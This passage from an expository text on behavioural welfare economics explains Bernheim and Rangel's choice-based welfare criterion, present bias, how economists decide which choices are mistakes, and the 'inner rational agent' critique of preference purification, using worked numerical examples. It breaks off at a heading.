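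This changes the result if A and B both deliver their benefits one period earlier, because the first self then prefers A. But Galperti and Strulovici also suggest that a planner could add up the well-being of all the selves, with weights that shrink by a factor of α each period. Those weights reproduce the long-run criterion, so B would score 15 and A would score 10. This sum counts the second self's enjoyment of B twice, once at a discount in the first self's well-being and again in the second self's own.

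## Welfare defined by unambiguous choice

The criteria so far all attribute preferences to a person, or to her selves, and then decide which of those preferences count. Bernheim and Rangel's 2008 framework skips this step and ranks options directly by her choices. One option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The framework leaves options unranked when her choices between them conflict.

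The framework starts with objects of choice, which can be anything a person might end up with, from a cup of tea to a lifetime of consumption. An ancillary condition is a feature of the choice situation that may change what the person chooses but that the economist doesn't count as part of the outcome, such as the order of a menu or the date of the choice. A generalized choice situation is a set of options together with an ancillary condition. Anna is in one such situation when she orders Friday's drink on Monday, and in another when she orders it on Friday. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations in which the economist uses the person's choices to judge her welfare. It can include every situation or leave some out, for instance those in which she misunderstood her options.

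The unambiguous choice relation, written P*, ranks x above y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, in any situation in the domain. Suppose Anna orders tea on Monday and coffee on Friday, but never orders hot water when tea or coffee is available. P* doesn't rank tea against coffee, but it ranks both above hot water. An economist can therefore say that Anna is worse off if the café serves only hot water, even though her choices conflict. Nobody can observe what she would do in every situation, so in practice the economist fills the gaps with a model of her behaviour, such as the β and δ model.

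### Why the date is an ancillary condition

An economist could remove any conflict by describing the options in more detail. "Coffee ordered on Monday" and "coffee ordered on Friday" would then be different options, and Anna's choices would be consistent. But if the descriptions included every detail, each option would appear in only one situation, and her choices could not guide anyone.

To decide whether a feature belongs to the outcome, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether it would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the outcome. The date of her choice fails this test. If a planner decides for her, the options become "A, chosen by the planner" and "B, chosen by the planner", and she has never chosen between those. Leaving the chooser out of the description doesn't help, because the planner would then have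 to give her B if he happened to decide in period 1 and A if he happened to decide in period 2. Bernheim and Rangel note that no existing work on time consistency adopts that standard.

The test is harder to apply to temptation. Someone who finds it unpleasant to refuse chocolate doesn't have to refuse it if a planner hands her the fruit. Having to refuse is therefore a condition of choice, although it also affects how she feels. An economist who classes it as ancillary will conclude that her choices conflict, though by her own account they don't. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists may classify conditions differently. Their method works with any classification, but the ranking can depend on which one is used.

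### Why choice has authority

Many economists would treat the choices as clues to what the person really wants. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) objects that the same choices are consistent with many different things she might want. He describes six readings of the β and δ model that cannot be distinguished using choice data but have different implications for welfare. On one reading, present bias is an error, so B is better. On another, her true discount factor is βδ, or 0.6 a period, and irrational anxiety about the distant future distorts her plan in period 1. Valued from period 1, A is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 15 = 5.4, so A is better. On a third, a patient planner inside her bargains with a doer who cares only about the present, and β measures the planner's bargaining power.

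Bernheim doubts that brain scans could show which self should determine welfare. Immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions of the brain, but activity in response to delayed rewards could reflect either sound planning or excessive worry about the future. P* avoids this problem because interpretations of a person's behavior that predict the same choices produce the same ranking.

Bernheim gives two kinds of reason why choice should matter even if it isn't a sign of something else. First, people tend to be better off when they get what they would consistently choose, and a society that respects choices may promote well-being better than one whose officials second-guess them. He admits that the link between consistent choice and well-being rests largely on introspection. Second, one can value self-determination for its own sake, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick did.

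These reasons can lead to different conclusions, as one of Bernheim's examples shows. A man who can split a prize with a partner always divides it equally, because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would then not feel guilty, but his choices could never reveal this. P* ranks the equal split first. That ranking is reasonable if self-determination is what matters, but it may be wrong if choice matters only as a guide to well-being. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that his views had evolved considerably and that he no longer agreed with all his earlier positions.

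### Circles and overruled choices

Bernheim and Rangel's first theorem shows that P* can't rank options in a circle, such as tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, which would make it of little use. Suppose it did, and the waiter offered Anna all three drinks. She couldn't choose coffee with tea available, juice with coffee available, or tea with juice available. But the framework assumes that she chooses something from every set of options (declining to drink would be a fourth option), so the circle is impossible.

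The proof relies on Anna's choice from all three drinks. In pairs, she may well choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, so a ranking based only on pairs would be circular. But if she picks tea from all three, she has chosen tea when juice was available, so P* no longer ranks juice above tea. It ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, and leaves tea and juice unranked.

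Bernheim and Rangel's second theorem is that P* is the most discerning welfare relation that never overrules a choice. A relation overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person chose. P* never does this, because if she chooses y when x is available, P* can't rank x above y. A relation that ranks nothing also never overrules a choice, but any relation that ranks x above y when P* doesn't will overrule one, because there is a situation in which she chooses y although x is available.

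By this standard, nobody can improve on a choice she makes within the domain by picking something else from the same options. Under the long-run criterion, she would do better not to take A in period 2, so applying that criterion means overruling her choice. An option can even count as best under P* in a set from which she never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. They allow that either strawberry jam or no jam may be best for her in the larger shop.

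### When P* agrees with the Pareto criterion

P* sometimes coincides with the multi-self Pareto criterion. Suppose a shopper will pay more for wine after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one, but chooses consistently when the number stays the same. An economist can treat her as a different self for each number. The domain is rectangular if it pairs every set of options with every ancillary condition, so that each self could face every set.

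Bernheim and Rangel's third theorem states that, on a rectangular domain, P* ranks x above y exactly when every self strictly prefers x. If all the selves prefer x, none of them will choose y when x is available. Conversely, if none of them ever chooses y when x is available, each must choose x when those are the only two options. (The usual Pareto criterion is slightly more permissive, since it allows some selves to be indifferent.)

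With present bias, the choice domain isn't rectangular, because nobody can choose her past. P* uses only choices the person could make, so when B pays 1, the period-3 self has no veto and A ranks first.

### Present bias and the βδ test

For a person with present bias, the ancillary condition covers more than a single date. It is the whole decision tree, meaning what she can choose in each period, including any chance to bind herself, and how each choice affects her later options. Bernheim and Rangel start by counting every conceivable tree, and they assume that she is sophisticated. Their fourth theorem compares two valuations. One is U_1, her utility in the first period under the β and δ model. The other discounts at βδ in every period:

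L = Σ (βδ)^(k−1) u(c_k),

where consuming nothing has a utility of 0. P* ranks B above A exactly when L(B) is greater than U_1(A). With β at 0.6 and δ at 1, option A scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on both measures, because it pays in period 2.

| B's payoff in period 3 | L(B) | U_1(B) | P* ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 | A |
| 15 | 5.4 | 9 | Neither |
| 20 | 7.2 | 12 | B |

The options are unranked when B pays between 10 and about 16.7, which is the range in which she reverses her plan.

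The proof works backwards from the last period. Each self can expect the next one to give up some of B's value for something immediate, and each such step can reduce that value by up to another factor of β. Bernheim and Rangel show that, when B is available, a sophisticated person never ends up with anything she values in period 1 at less than L(B). They also show how to build a tree in which she ends up with an outcome of that value.

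To see how such a tree works, suppose B pays 20 in period 4 instead. In a direct choice she prefers B to A in period 1, by 12 to 6, and in period 2, by 12 to 10. Suppose also that in period 1 she can either lock in A or carry on. If she carries on, she can take 8 units in period 2, or carry on again and choose in period 3 between 13 units at once and B's 20 a period later. In period 3 she would take the 13, because B is worth only 12 to her then. In period 2 she would take the 8, because the 13 is worth only 7.8. So in period 1 she locks in A, which is worth 6 to her, because the 8 is worth only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. She has chosen A although B was available, so P* doesn't rank B above A. P* would rank B above A only if B paid more than 27.8.

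A naive person with the same bias would not lock in A, because in period 1 she would expect to hold out for the 20. In period 3 she would then take the 13. She would not choose A over B in any other tree either, so P* ranks B first for her. It is hard to see why B should be better than A only for the person who fails to foresee her own reversals. Since most people seem to be at least partly naive, P* may leave options unranked less often than the theorem suggests.

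Counting every tree also means that P* can fail to rank a plan above one that is plainly worse. For example, P* doesn't rank 15 units in period 3 against 10 units in period 3, because L is 5.4 for the first and U_1 is 6 for the second. In the tree behind this result, she can lock in the 10 in period 1, or choose in period 2 between 9.5 units at once and the 15 a period later. She knows she would take the 9.5, which is worth only 5.7 to her in period 1, so she locks in the 10.

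Bernheim acknowledges that P* can fail to rank a plan above one that gives less in every period. He replies that anyone uncomfortable with this is implicitly judging that such trees should not count, and could make that judgement explicit by removing them from the domain. This is a fair reply, but it means that the assessment of her welfare depends largely on the choice of domain.

### The price of ambiguity

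Economists often measure a loss by the payment that would make up for it, the compensating variation. Bernheim and Rangel replace this single figure with two when a person's choices conflict. The person unambiguously chooses the new situation with the payment over the old one if the payment is above the upper figure, CV-A, and unambiguously chooses the old situation if it is below the lower figure, CV-B.

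Suppose coffee costs €2, and Anna would pay up to €5 for a cup after seeing a high number but only €3 after seeing a low one. If the café stops serving coffee, her loss, net of the price, is €3 or €1. A payment above €3 compensates her whichever number she has seen, and one below €1 never does. Between €1 and €3, whether the payment compensates her depends on the number, and P* provides no basis for preferring one number to the other.

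The same method applies to present bias. If a person must give up A and receives 9 units in period 3 instead, the lower figure is 1 more unit in period 3 and the upper figure is about 7.7. Without present bias, both would be 1.

If the café changes only the layout of its menu, the range from the lower figure to the upper figure always includes zero. A nudge that leaves the options unchanged is therefore never an unambiguous gain or loss in itself, as long as choices made under both layouts count. An advocate of nudging has to argue that choices made under one layout deserve less weight.

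### Long horizons

P* can rank very few options against each other when the periods are short and the horizon is long, as Bernheim and Rangel concede. Suppose A yields 10 units tomorrow, B yields its units on some later day, and δ is 1. The table shows how much B must yield before P* ranks it above A. Under the long-run criterion, B ranks above A if it yields more than 10.

| β | B pays in 2 days | B pays in 30 days | B pays in 365 days |
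|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 44 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 388 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 14.4 |

With β at 0.95, she would choose 11 units in a year over 10 tomorrow in a direct choice, whether she made it today or tomorrow. P* still does not rank the two options, because some decision trees expose her to temptation every day for a year. The possibility of such a tree is weak evidence that 10 units tomorrow might be better for her.

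The results also depend on a limit to how bad things can get. Bernheim and Rangel note that if utility has no upper or lower bound, as with the widely used logarithmic form, P* doesn't rank any plan with positive consumption in every period above any other. They regard the problem as an artefact of the model, since it arises when a future choice could do a person unlimited harm.

Another of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems shows how permissive the criterion is. If firms maximise profits, there are no standard market failures, and all choices count, then any competitive market is efficient, in the sense that no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everyone. This holds however inconsistently consumers behave. Bernheim and Rangel stress how general the result is, but it is general partly because inconsistent choices leave few alternatives that P* could rank higher.

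Bernheim and Rangel's main reply to the charge that P* ranks too few options is that it converges to the standard criterion as anomalies shrink. Suppose a person's choices in every situation approach those of someone who consistently maximises a utility function. If y gives clearly more utility than x, her choices will eventually be so close to the best available option that she never picks x when y is available, and P* will then rank y above x. The upper and lower compensating variations also converge to the standard compensating variation. The usual Pareto criterion lacks this property, since later selves keep their veto even when β is 1. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that economists could adopt their framework before settling how large the anomalies are.

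The convergence holds, but the longer the horizon, the smaller an anomaly has to be. A β of 0.99 makes little difference over two days but a large one over a year. At Cheung and colleagues' average of 0.75 for non-monetary rewards, a payoff in thirty days would have to exceed about 42,000 units to rank above 10 units tomorrow. For decisions such as saving for retirement, P* is informative only if the economist narrows the domain.

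### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar way of describing choices. A is a set of alternatives and f is a frame, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. The pair corresponds to a generalized choice situation, but calling something a frame requires a judgement about what is rational. An ancillary condition only has to be something the planner sets aside, so an economist can treat the date of choice as ancillary without claiming that a rational person would ignore it.

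Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which a transitive ranking reproduces everything a person might choose, meaning that she picks an alternative under some frame exactly when nothing else in the set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel's second theorem implies that if any ranking can do this, P* can. No ranking can reproduce Anna's choices among the three drinks. P* leaves tea and juice unranked, so both count as best when they are the only options, but she always chooses juice from that pair.

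Salant and Rubinstein argue that even where such a ranking exists, economists need to study how frames affect choice. If an employee sometimes chooses one pension plan and sometimes another, a ranking can record that neither is better than the other. But it can't show that she keeps whichever plan her employer has made the default, which someone would need to know to predict the effect of changing the default.

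Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, use this kind of knowledge differently. They assume that a person has underlying preferences and that some cognitive process distorts them differently in different circumstances. They then infer those preferences from her conflicting choices, for example when she settles for the first option that seems good enough or makes small errors in assessing her options. Their approach therefore relies on the hidden preferences that Bernheim and Rangel wanted to do without. An economist who knows the process may be able to rank options that P* leaves unranked, but the ranking is only as reliable as the account of how the process distorts her choices.

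## Deciding which choices are mistakes

A single contrary choice stops P* from ranking one option above another. Discarding choices from the welfare-relevant domain can therefore add rankings to P*, but it can't reverse one.

Discarding one choice as a mistake can determine which option ranks first. Suppose A is 10 units in period 2 and B is 15 units in period 3, and the domain contains only two direct choices between them. The person chooses B in period 1 and A in period 2. If an economist keeps both choices, the options are unranked. If he discards the period 2 choice, B ranks first, and if he discards the period 1 choice, A does. He therefore needs a good reason for discarding either.

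He also can't discard too many choices, because Bernheim and Rangel's proof that P* is never circular requires that at least one choice remain from every finite set of options. Anna's choices between pairs of drinks were circular, and P* would have been circular too without her choice from all three.

### Misunderstanding the options

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice if the person was wrong about what she was choosing from. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who suffer many injuries and deaths because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a bus thinks he is crossing an empty road. An economist should infer what he wants from what he does when he is watching the traffic.

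Evidence for discarding a choice can come from outside the choices themselves. Suppose a person picks one option when someone describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. Bernheim and Rangel would follow the first choice if they learned that the room was dark, that the person was blind or that a brain scan showed damage to his visual system. These facts make it likely that he missed some of the information, though they don't show what he wants.

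In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel applied this reasoning to drugs. One system in the brain learns which cues tend to precede a reward. Repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction around cues the user associates with the drug and exaggerate the coming reward. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that welfare judgements should disregard what the user chooses near those cues and follow her choices in other conditions, such as arrangements she makes in advance.

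The argument depends on interpreting brain activity as a prediction of reward. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue precedes the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead, and activity dips if the reward doesn't follow. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts such signals as evidence about a model of how someone learns and decides, provided that the link between signal and model holds across tasks and people and that rival models don't explain the data equally well. Brain data can then distinguish between two models that predict the same choices.

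Zhu describes a model in which a drug cue shifts weight from a person's long-run utility to her short-run utility. In that model she may forecast the drug's effects correctly but care less about the later ones. If the cue distorts her forecast, she has misunderstood her options, but if it changes her priorities, an economist needs some other reason to overrule her. Brain data might show whether the cue affects her forecast or her priorities, but Zhu writes that "no measurement of any kind selects the welfare criterion itself".

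### Characterization failure and present bias

Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular if economists learn those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim's 2016 paper offers a definition that avoids this problem, and Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) develop it in a handbook chapter also called *Behavioral Public Economics*.

The definition has two parts. First, there must be some other situation in which the person would pick an option she has turned down here. Second, her choice must rest on a view of the options or their outcomes that conflicts with the information available to her. Bernheim calls this characterization failure. If it affects only one of the two conflicting choices, that choice is the mistake.

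Neither a reversal nor faulty reasoning is enough alone to show that a choice was a mistake. A reversal doesn't show which choice is wrong, or even that either is, since the person may form a fresh judgement each time. Faulty reasoning can still lead to the right choice, as when a pedestrian looks the wrong way but crosses safely.

Bernheim and Taubinsky distinguish four possible objections to a person's choice: she is wrong about which actions are open to her, she is wrong about their consequences, she fails to work out which action best serves her aims, or she has the wrong aims. Characterization failure covers the first two. The third is hard to detect without already knowing her aims. Bernheim and Taubinsky refuse to count aims as mistakes, and they note that people who complain of "weakness of will" often present a disagreement about aims as a failure to pursue them.

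On this definition, present bias is not in general a mistake. An Amsterdam employee who takes a Mars bar at four in the afternoon knows what it is and roughly what it will do to her. Bernheim and Taubinsky find little general evidence that people misunderstand their options when they choose on the spot, and they stress that the malfunction in addiction is specific to addiction. They suspect that some economists favour the long-run criterion out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their values on everyone else. They cite the adage that few people on their deathbeds regret spending too little time at the office. This is weak evidence, since a dying person has her own bias when she judges sacrifices her younger selves would have had to make.

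Under this definition, the plan could even be the mistake. In an Amsterdam study, people who planned after lunch were less likely to choose an unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry than people who planned while hungry. If the people who planned after lunch failed to foresee their hunger, their advance choice was the error.

Naivety is different, because a naive person is wrong about what will happen. Suppose the film-goer has a β of 0.5 and must miss one of four weekly films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units in turn, to write a report. In week 1 she expects to write it in week 2, a loss she values at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she doesn't give up the film worth 3. But she will keep putting the report off and miss the film worth 13, a loss she values in week 1 at 6.5. She would have written the report at once if she had known that waiting would lead to this. An economist can therefore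 call the delay a mistake by her own week 1 standards, without setting β to 1. A person who takes A in period 2 with full knowledge of B makes no such error.

### Keeping only one-shot choices

Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding choices that don't fit a coherent pattern. It is hard to decide how many choices must fit together, because any single choice is coherent by itself. For present bias, they suggest keeping one-shot choices, in which the person commits at one date to everything she will do, and discarding choices she makes in stages. All her one-shot choices at a given date maximise the same utility function, whereas a staged choice mixes her preferences from several dates.

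They reach the same welfare rankings if they keep only one-shot choices between two options, reasoning that people may handle simple decisions better. Outside the β and δ model, that rule could bring back circles like Anna's.

Keeping only one-shot choices lets P* rank many more pairs of options over long horizons. The table shows how many units an option must yield at a later date to rank above 10 units tomorrow when δ = 1.

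| β and date of the later payoff | Counting every decision tree | Counting one-shot choices only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, in 365 days | 1.3 billion | 10.5 |
| 0.75, in 30 days | 42,000 | 13.3 |
| 0.6, in 2 days | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The huge figures came from trees that expose the person to a new temptation every day, and those trees are now gone. P* also now ranks 15 units in period 3 above 10 units in period 3, as it should. But the last row, the choice between A and B, doesn't change, because its conflict is between two one-shot choices.

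Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 11 applies when a person can spread a sum of money over her life at a fixed rate of interest. Under the theorem, a spending plan is best for her exactly when it maximises U_1, the utility of her first self, which includes present bias. When the first period is a small part of a long life, that plan is close to the one that maximises U_1 with β set to 1, so Bernheim and Rangel see the theorem as a justification for the judgements behind the long-run criterion.

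Theorem 12 connects one-shot choices to a "robust" version of the multi-self Pareto criterion, which allows each later self any attitude to her past. A plan is a robust optimum if there is no set of attitudes under which every self would strictly prefer some other available plan. According to the theorem, the robust optima are exactly the plans that P* can't improve on when only one-shot choices count. If B yields only 1, for instance, the period-3 self no longer rules out a unanimous preference for A, because she might value having enjoyed A enough to prefer it.

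When B gives 15, the period-2 self still has a veto. She prefers A, valuing it at 10 and B at 9, while the period-1 self prefers B, valuing A at 6 and B at 9. The period-2 self's only past is period 1, when both options give her nothing, so no attitude to the past can change her ranking, and A and B remain unranked.

A small change to A makes the first self decisive. Suppose A also comes with a sweet worth 0.01 units in period 1. The two options now differ in period 1, so the person has to choose between them then. The period-1 self values B at 9 and A at 6.01, so P* ranks B above A, though it left them unranked before the sweet was added to A.

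The proof of Theorem 11 relies on the same effect. With an ordinary budget, a person can always move a little spending into or out of the first period. So if her first self dislikes a plan, a better one exists that differs from it in period 1, and only the first self can choose between the two. She has this authority because the analysis starts with her. If it started in period 2, the self who wants A would be first, and the result would be A.

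### Inferring preferences from a theory of error

Another approach is to begin with a theory of how errors arise and work backwards from a person's choices to the preferences behind them. Manzini and Mariotti made the general case for such models in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014). Bernheim and Taubinsky give an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, in which a gambler believes that tails is due after a run of heads. His bets can reveal both his false belief and his attitude to risk. An economist can then replace the belief with the true probability of one half and work out which bets would suit him. (Critics deny that people have such error-free preferences waiting to be found.)

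A theory of error can yield a ranking that the person never expressed. Suppose Anna ranks coffee first, tea second and juice third on Monday, and tea first, juice second and coffee third on Friday. P* ranks tea above juice but leaves the other pairs unranked, because the two days agree only on tea and juice. Assume, in the spirit of Rubinstein and Salant's method, that each day's report differs from her true ranking by at most one swap of adjacent drinks. The only ranking within one swap of both reports is tea, coffee, juice.

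In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), Apesteguia and Ballester propose a way to derive a welfare ranking from any set of observed choices. For each possible ranking of the options, they count how many available options it places above the one the person chose, and add up these counts over all her choices. They take the ranking with the lowest total as the measure of her welfare, and call that total the swaps index.

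This method can contradict P*. In the earlier example, Anna chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and she chose tea from all three. The table gives the totals for three of the six possible rankings, first if she makes each choice once, and then if she chooses juice over tea three times. The other three rankings never have the lowest total.

| Ranking, best first | Each choice made once | Juice chosen over tea three times |
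|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 1 | 3 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 3 | 3 |

When she makes each choice once, the index treats her choice of juice over tea as the mistake, so it ranks tea above juice, a pair that P* leaves unranked. When she chooses juice over tea three times, the index ranks juice above coffee. P* ranks coffee above juice in both cases because she never chooses juice when coffee is available.

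The index assumes that common choices are more likely to be right than rare ones. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that if the conditions that cause errors are common, the rare choices may be the best guide. For example, a visitor to Britain may look the wrong way at most crossings. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar objection to counting the selves who favour the long-run view, because counting how often people face each kind of choice might support the short-run view instead.

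Goldin and Reck rely on people whose choices don't change with the frame. If someone chooses the same thing under both frames, an economist can treat that choice as that person's preference without knowing which frame causes errors. In Amsterdam, about 29 people chose fruit both times and about 96 chose an unhealthy snack both times, so about 77% of the consistent choosers preferred the unhealthy snack. This doesn't show what was best for the other 75, whose choices conflicted. Applying the same percentage to them would mean assuming that they have the same underlying preferences as the consistent choosers. Bernheim and Taubinsky consider the method useful but limited in scope.

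People who choose consistently can also be wrong. In one of Bernheim and Taubinsky's examples, a man prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges, so he takes an apple over a banana every time. If every choice in the domain involves this confusion, P* ranks apples above bananas, while a correct model of his error ranks bananas above apples. If the domain includes a situation in which he recognises the apple, his choices conflict, and an economist can discard the confused ones as characterization failures. P* then ranks bananas above apples, as the model does.

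### Whether any test avoids a value judgement

The least controversial mistakes are choices that are worse than an available alternative in every respect that matters. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a study of a large American firm in which most employees chose a health plan that was worse than another on offer. The plans differed only in their premiums and how they shared costs, and some plans with low deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurance does) cost more in extra premiums than they could ever save. We only have to assume that people prefer more money to less to call this a mistake. But this test can't rank A and B, because each gives the person something at a time when the other gives her nothing.

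Characterization failure applies to more choices, but it relies on the principle that each person is the best judge of her own ends. Bernheim and Taubinsky openly defend this principle, arguing that her life is hers to direct and that nobody else has direct access to her experience. Sunstein (2020) argues instead that the presumption in favour of people's choices should give way when the ends they choose make their lives go worse. For example, someone may die early or fall seriously ill in exchange for benefits that are inadequate on any plausible account of welfare. Sunstein thinks the problem in such cases may be a philosophical question about what makes a life good, rather than missing information or bias.

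Model-based methods require a further judgement whenever choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention evidence that the weather affects people's decisions about the future. If a model gives a person one stable preference, the analyst has to treat her choices on either rainy or sunny days as distorted, although nobody has shown which. With P*, the analyst can keep both sets of choices and leave the options unranked.

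Even the idea of understanding one's options involves a value judgement. A person planning next week's snack may know that she will be hungry but fail to imagine how the hunger will feel. When the day comes and she reaches for the chocolate, she may know how it affects her health but give this little thought. If understanding only requires knowing the facts, she understands her options both times. If it also requires vividly imagining the hunger, she may not understand them when she plans, and if it requires keeping the health effects firmly in mind, she may not understand them when she chooses on the day. An economist who adopts one of these stricter standards has largely decided which choice to treat as the mistake.

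## The inner rational agent critique

Some economists judge a person's welfare by the preferences she would have acted on had she reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues criticise this approach, which Hausman calls preference purification. They argue that it assumes a consistent chooser beneath the person's psychology, and that nobody has shown there is one.

Their main target is the work of Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't just give customers what they want, because what they take depends on how she arranges the food. Sunstein and Thaler advise her to pick the arrangement that makes customers better off, and in their later work they add "as judged by themselves".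 They mean the judgement customers would reach with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

This helps the director only if those ideal choices stay the same however she arranges the counter. If they also changed with the display, she would have no fixed standard for choosing a display. According to Infante and colleagues, Sunstein and Thaler assume that the ideal choices stay the same but never defend that assumption.

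### The argument and its cases

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at each of a range of prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Both groups had the same options, a mug or the money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. This is probably because losing something affects people more than gaining it. Infante and colleagues agree that already holding the mug is a poor reason to value it at twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

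Their argument has four steps:

1. Preference purification treats choices as errors when they depend on something with no bearing on the person's interests, such as the position of a cake on a counter.
2. Calling such a choice an error presupposes that error-free reasoning would have given her one ranking of the options in every context.
3. Psychology has not identified any form of reasoning that reliably produces such a ranking, and the economists who purify preferences don't describe one.
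4. They are therefore assuming that each person has a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that her psychology interferes with it.

Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent and describe it as trapped inside a psychological shell. Purification needs the right answer because it uses that answer to measure welfare. The second step might be too strong if purification only had to detect errors, since we can often do that without knowing the right answer. For example, two different totals for the same bill show that somebody has added it up wrongly.

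The argument allows that some choices are mistakes. Energy suppliers sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that economists can reasonably call this a mistake. We can safely assume that a customer would rather pay less for the same energy, and which bill is lower doesn't depend on how she sees it. We can also spell out how she should have reasoned: estimate her use, work out each bill and compare them. There is no similar way to calculate what a mug is worth to a student, or how much enjoyment of cake would make up for the harm to the health of Joe, a customer in the cafeteria.

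Asking people how happy they are doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When people judge their satisfaction with life, they give more weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about, so these judgements can also vary with the context.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

The third step is the most open to challenge, and Infante and colleagues defend it with a thought experiment. Joe takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. Infante and colleagues ask whether he would choose the same food wherever the director put it.

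SuperReasoner would choose the same food regardless of how the foods were displayed if his reasoning showed that it was better, all things considered. But the facts about health and enjoyment don't determine how much weight each deserves, and the critics know of no argument that a formula for combining them must exist. If reasoning doesn't settle which food is better, SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards the one at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Someone with no defects of reasoning could therefore make different choices in different contexts.

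Even if a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could meet this requirement by adopting an arbitrary ranking and keeping to it. But the director wants to know what is better for Joe, and she can't learn that from a ranking that an imaginary person made up.

Another possible reply is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the automatic processes when they run into difficulty. We therefore can't assume that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. Both the evolutionary part of this answer and the assumption it challenges are speculative.

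### Whether giving in to cake is an error

Sunstein and Thaler include weak self-control among the defects that purification should correct. But self-control only helps a person act on a judgement she has already made. If Joe thinks fruit would be better as he reaches for the cake, he is acting against his own judgement, and with Gandhi's self-control he would take the fruit. If he weighs health against enjoyment at the counter and decides on the cake, more self-control won't change what he takes.

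The person who takes A in period 2 is like the second Joe. She has calculated correctly and done what she decided to do. An economist who calls her choice an error has to claim that she should have given the future more weight, and nothing in her reasoning shows this.

People do sometimes act against their own judgement. Infante and colleagues accept that a model of two conflicting systems in the brain may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They are more sceptical of using such models to explain everyday inconsistencies.

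### When economists treat a parameter as a bias

Infante and colleagues suspect that the way economists build models draws them to purification. Economists often start with the standard model of rational choice and add a parameter for some psychological effect. They are then tempted to treat the parameter as the size of a mistake and to remove the mistake by resetting the parameter, for example by setting β to 1.

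The critics' own example comes from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has only the patient's earlier answers to a survey about medical risks to guide her, and those answers are inconsistent. Bleichrodt et al. suggest fitting a model in which the patient gives distorted weights to probabilities, and then replacing those weights with the true probabilities.

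Infante and colleagues test this method on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each.

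The fitted model explains the two choices by giving the step from 99% to 100% more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Resetting the weights removes the inconsistency, but it is hard to say what error this corrects. The person chooses as if he had false beliefs about the probabilities, even though the experimenter has just told him what they are and he could repeat them accurately. In the same way, the person who takes A acts as if B paid 9 units, although she knows it pays 15.

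Infante and colleagues don't object to such adjustments if economists present them as "regularisation", which means fitting untidy data to the categories of a model. For example, a model of unemployment might assume that every job seeker has one home. An economist who uses it has to assign one home to people who have two or none, but he needn't claim that they really live there. Similarly, he could set β to 1 because he needs a single ranking, but he could not then justify a policy by saying that it merely corrects people's errors.

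### Hausman's reply

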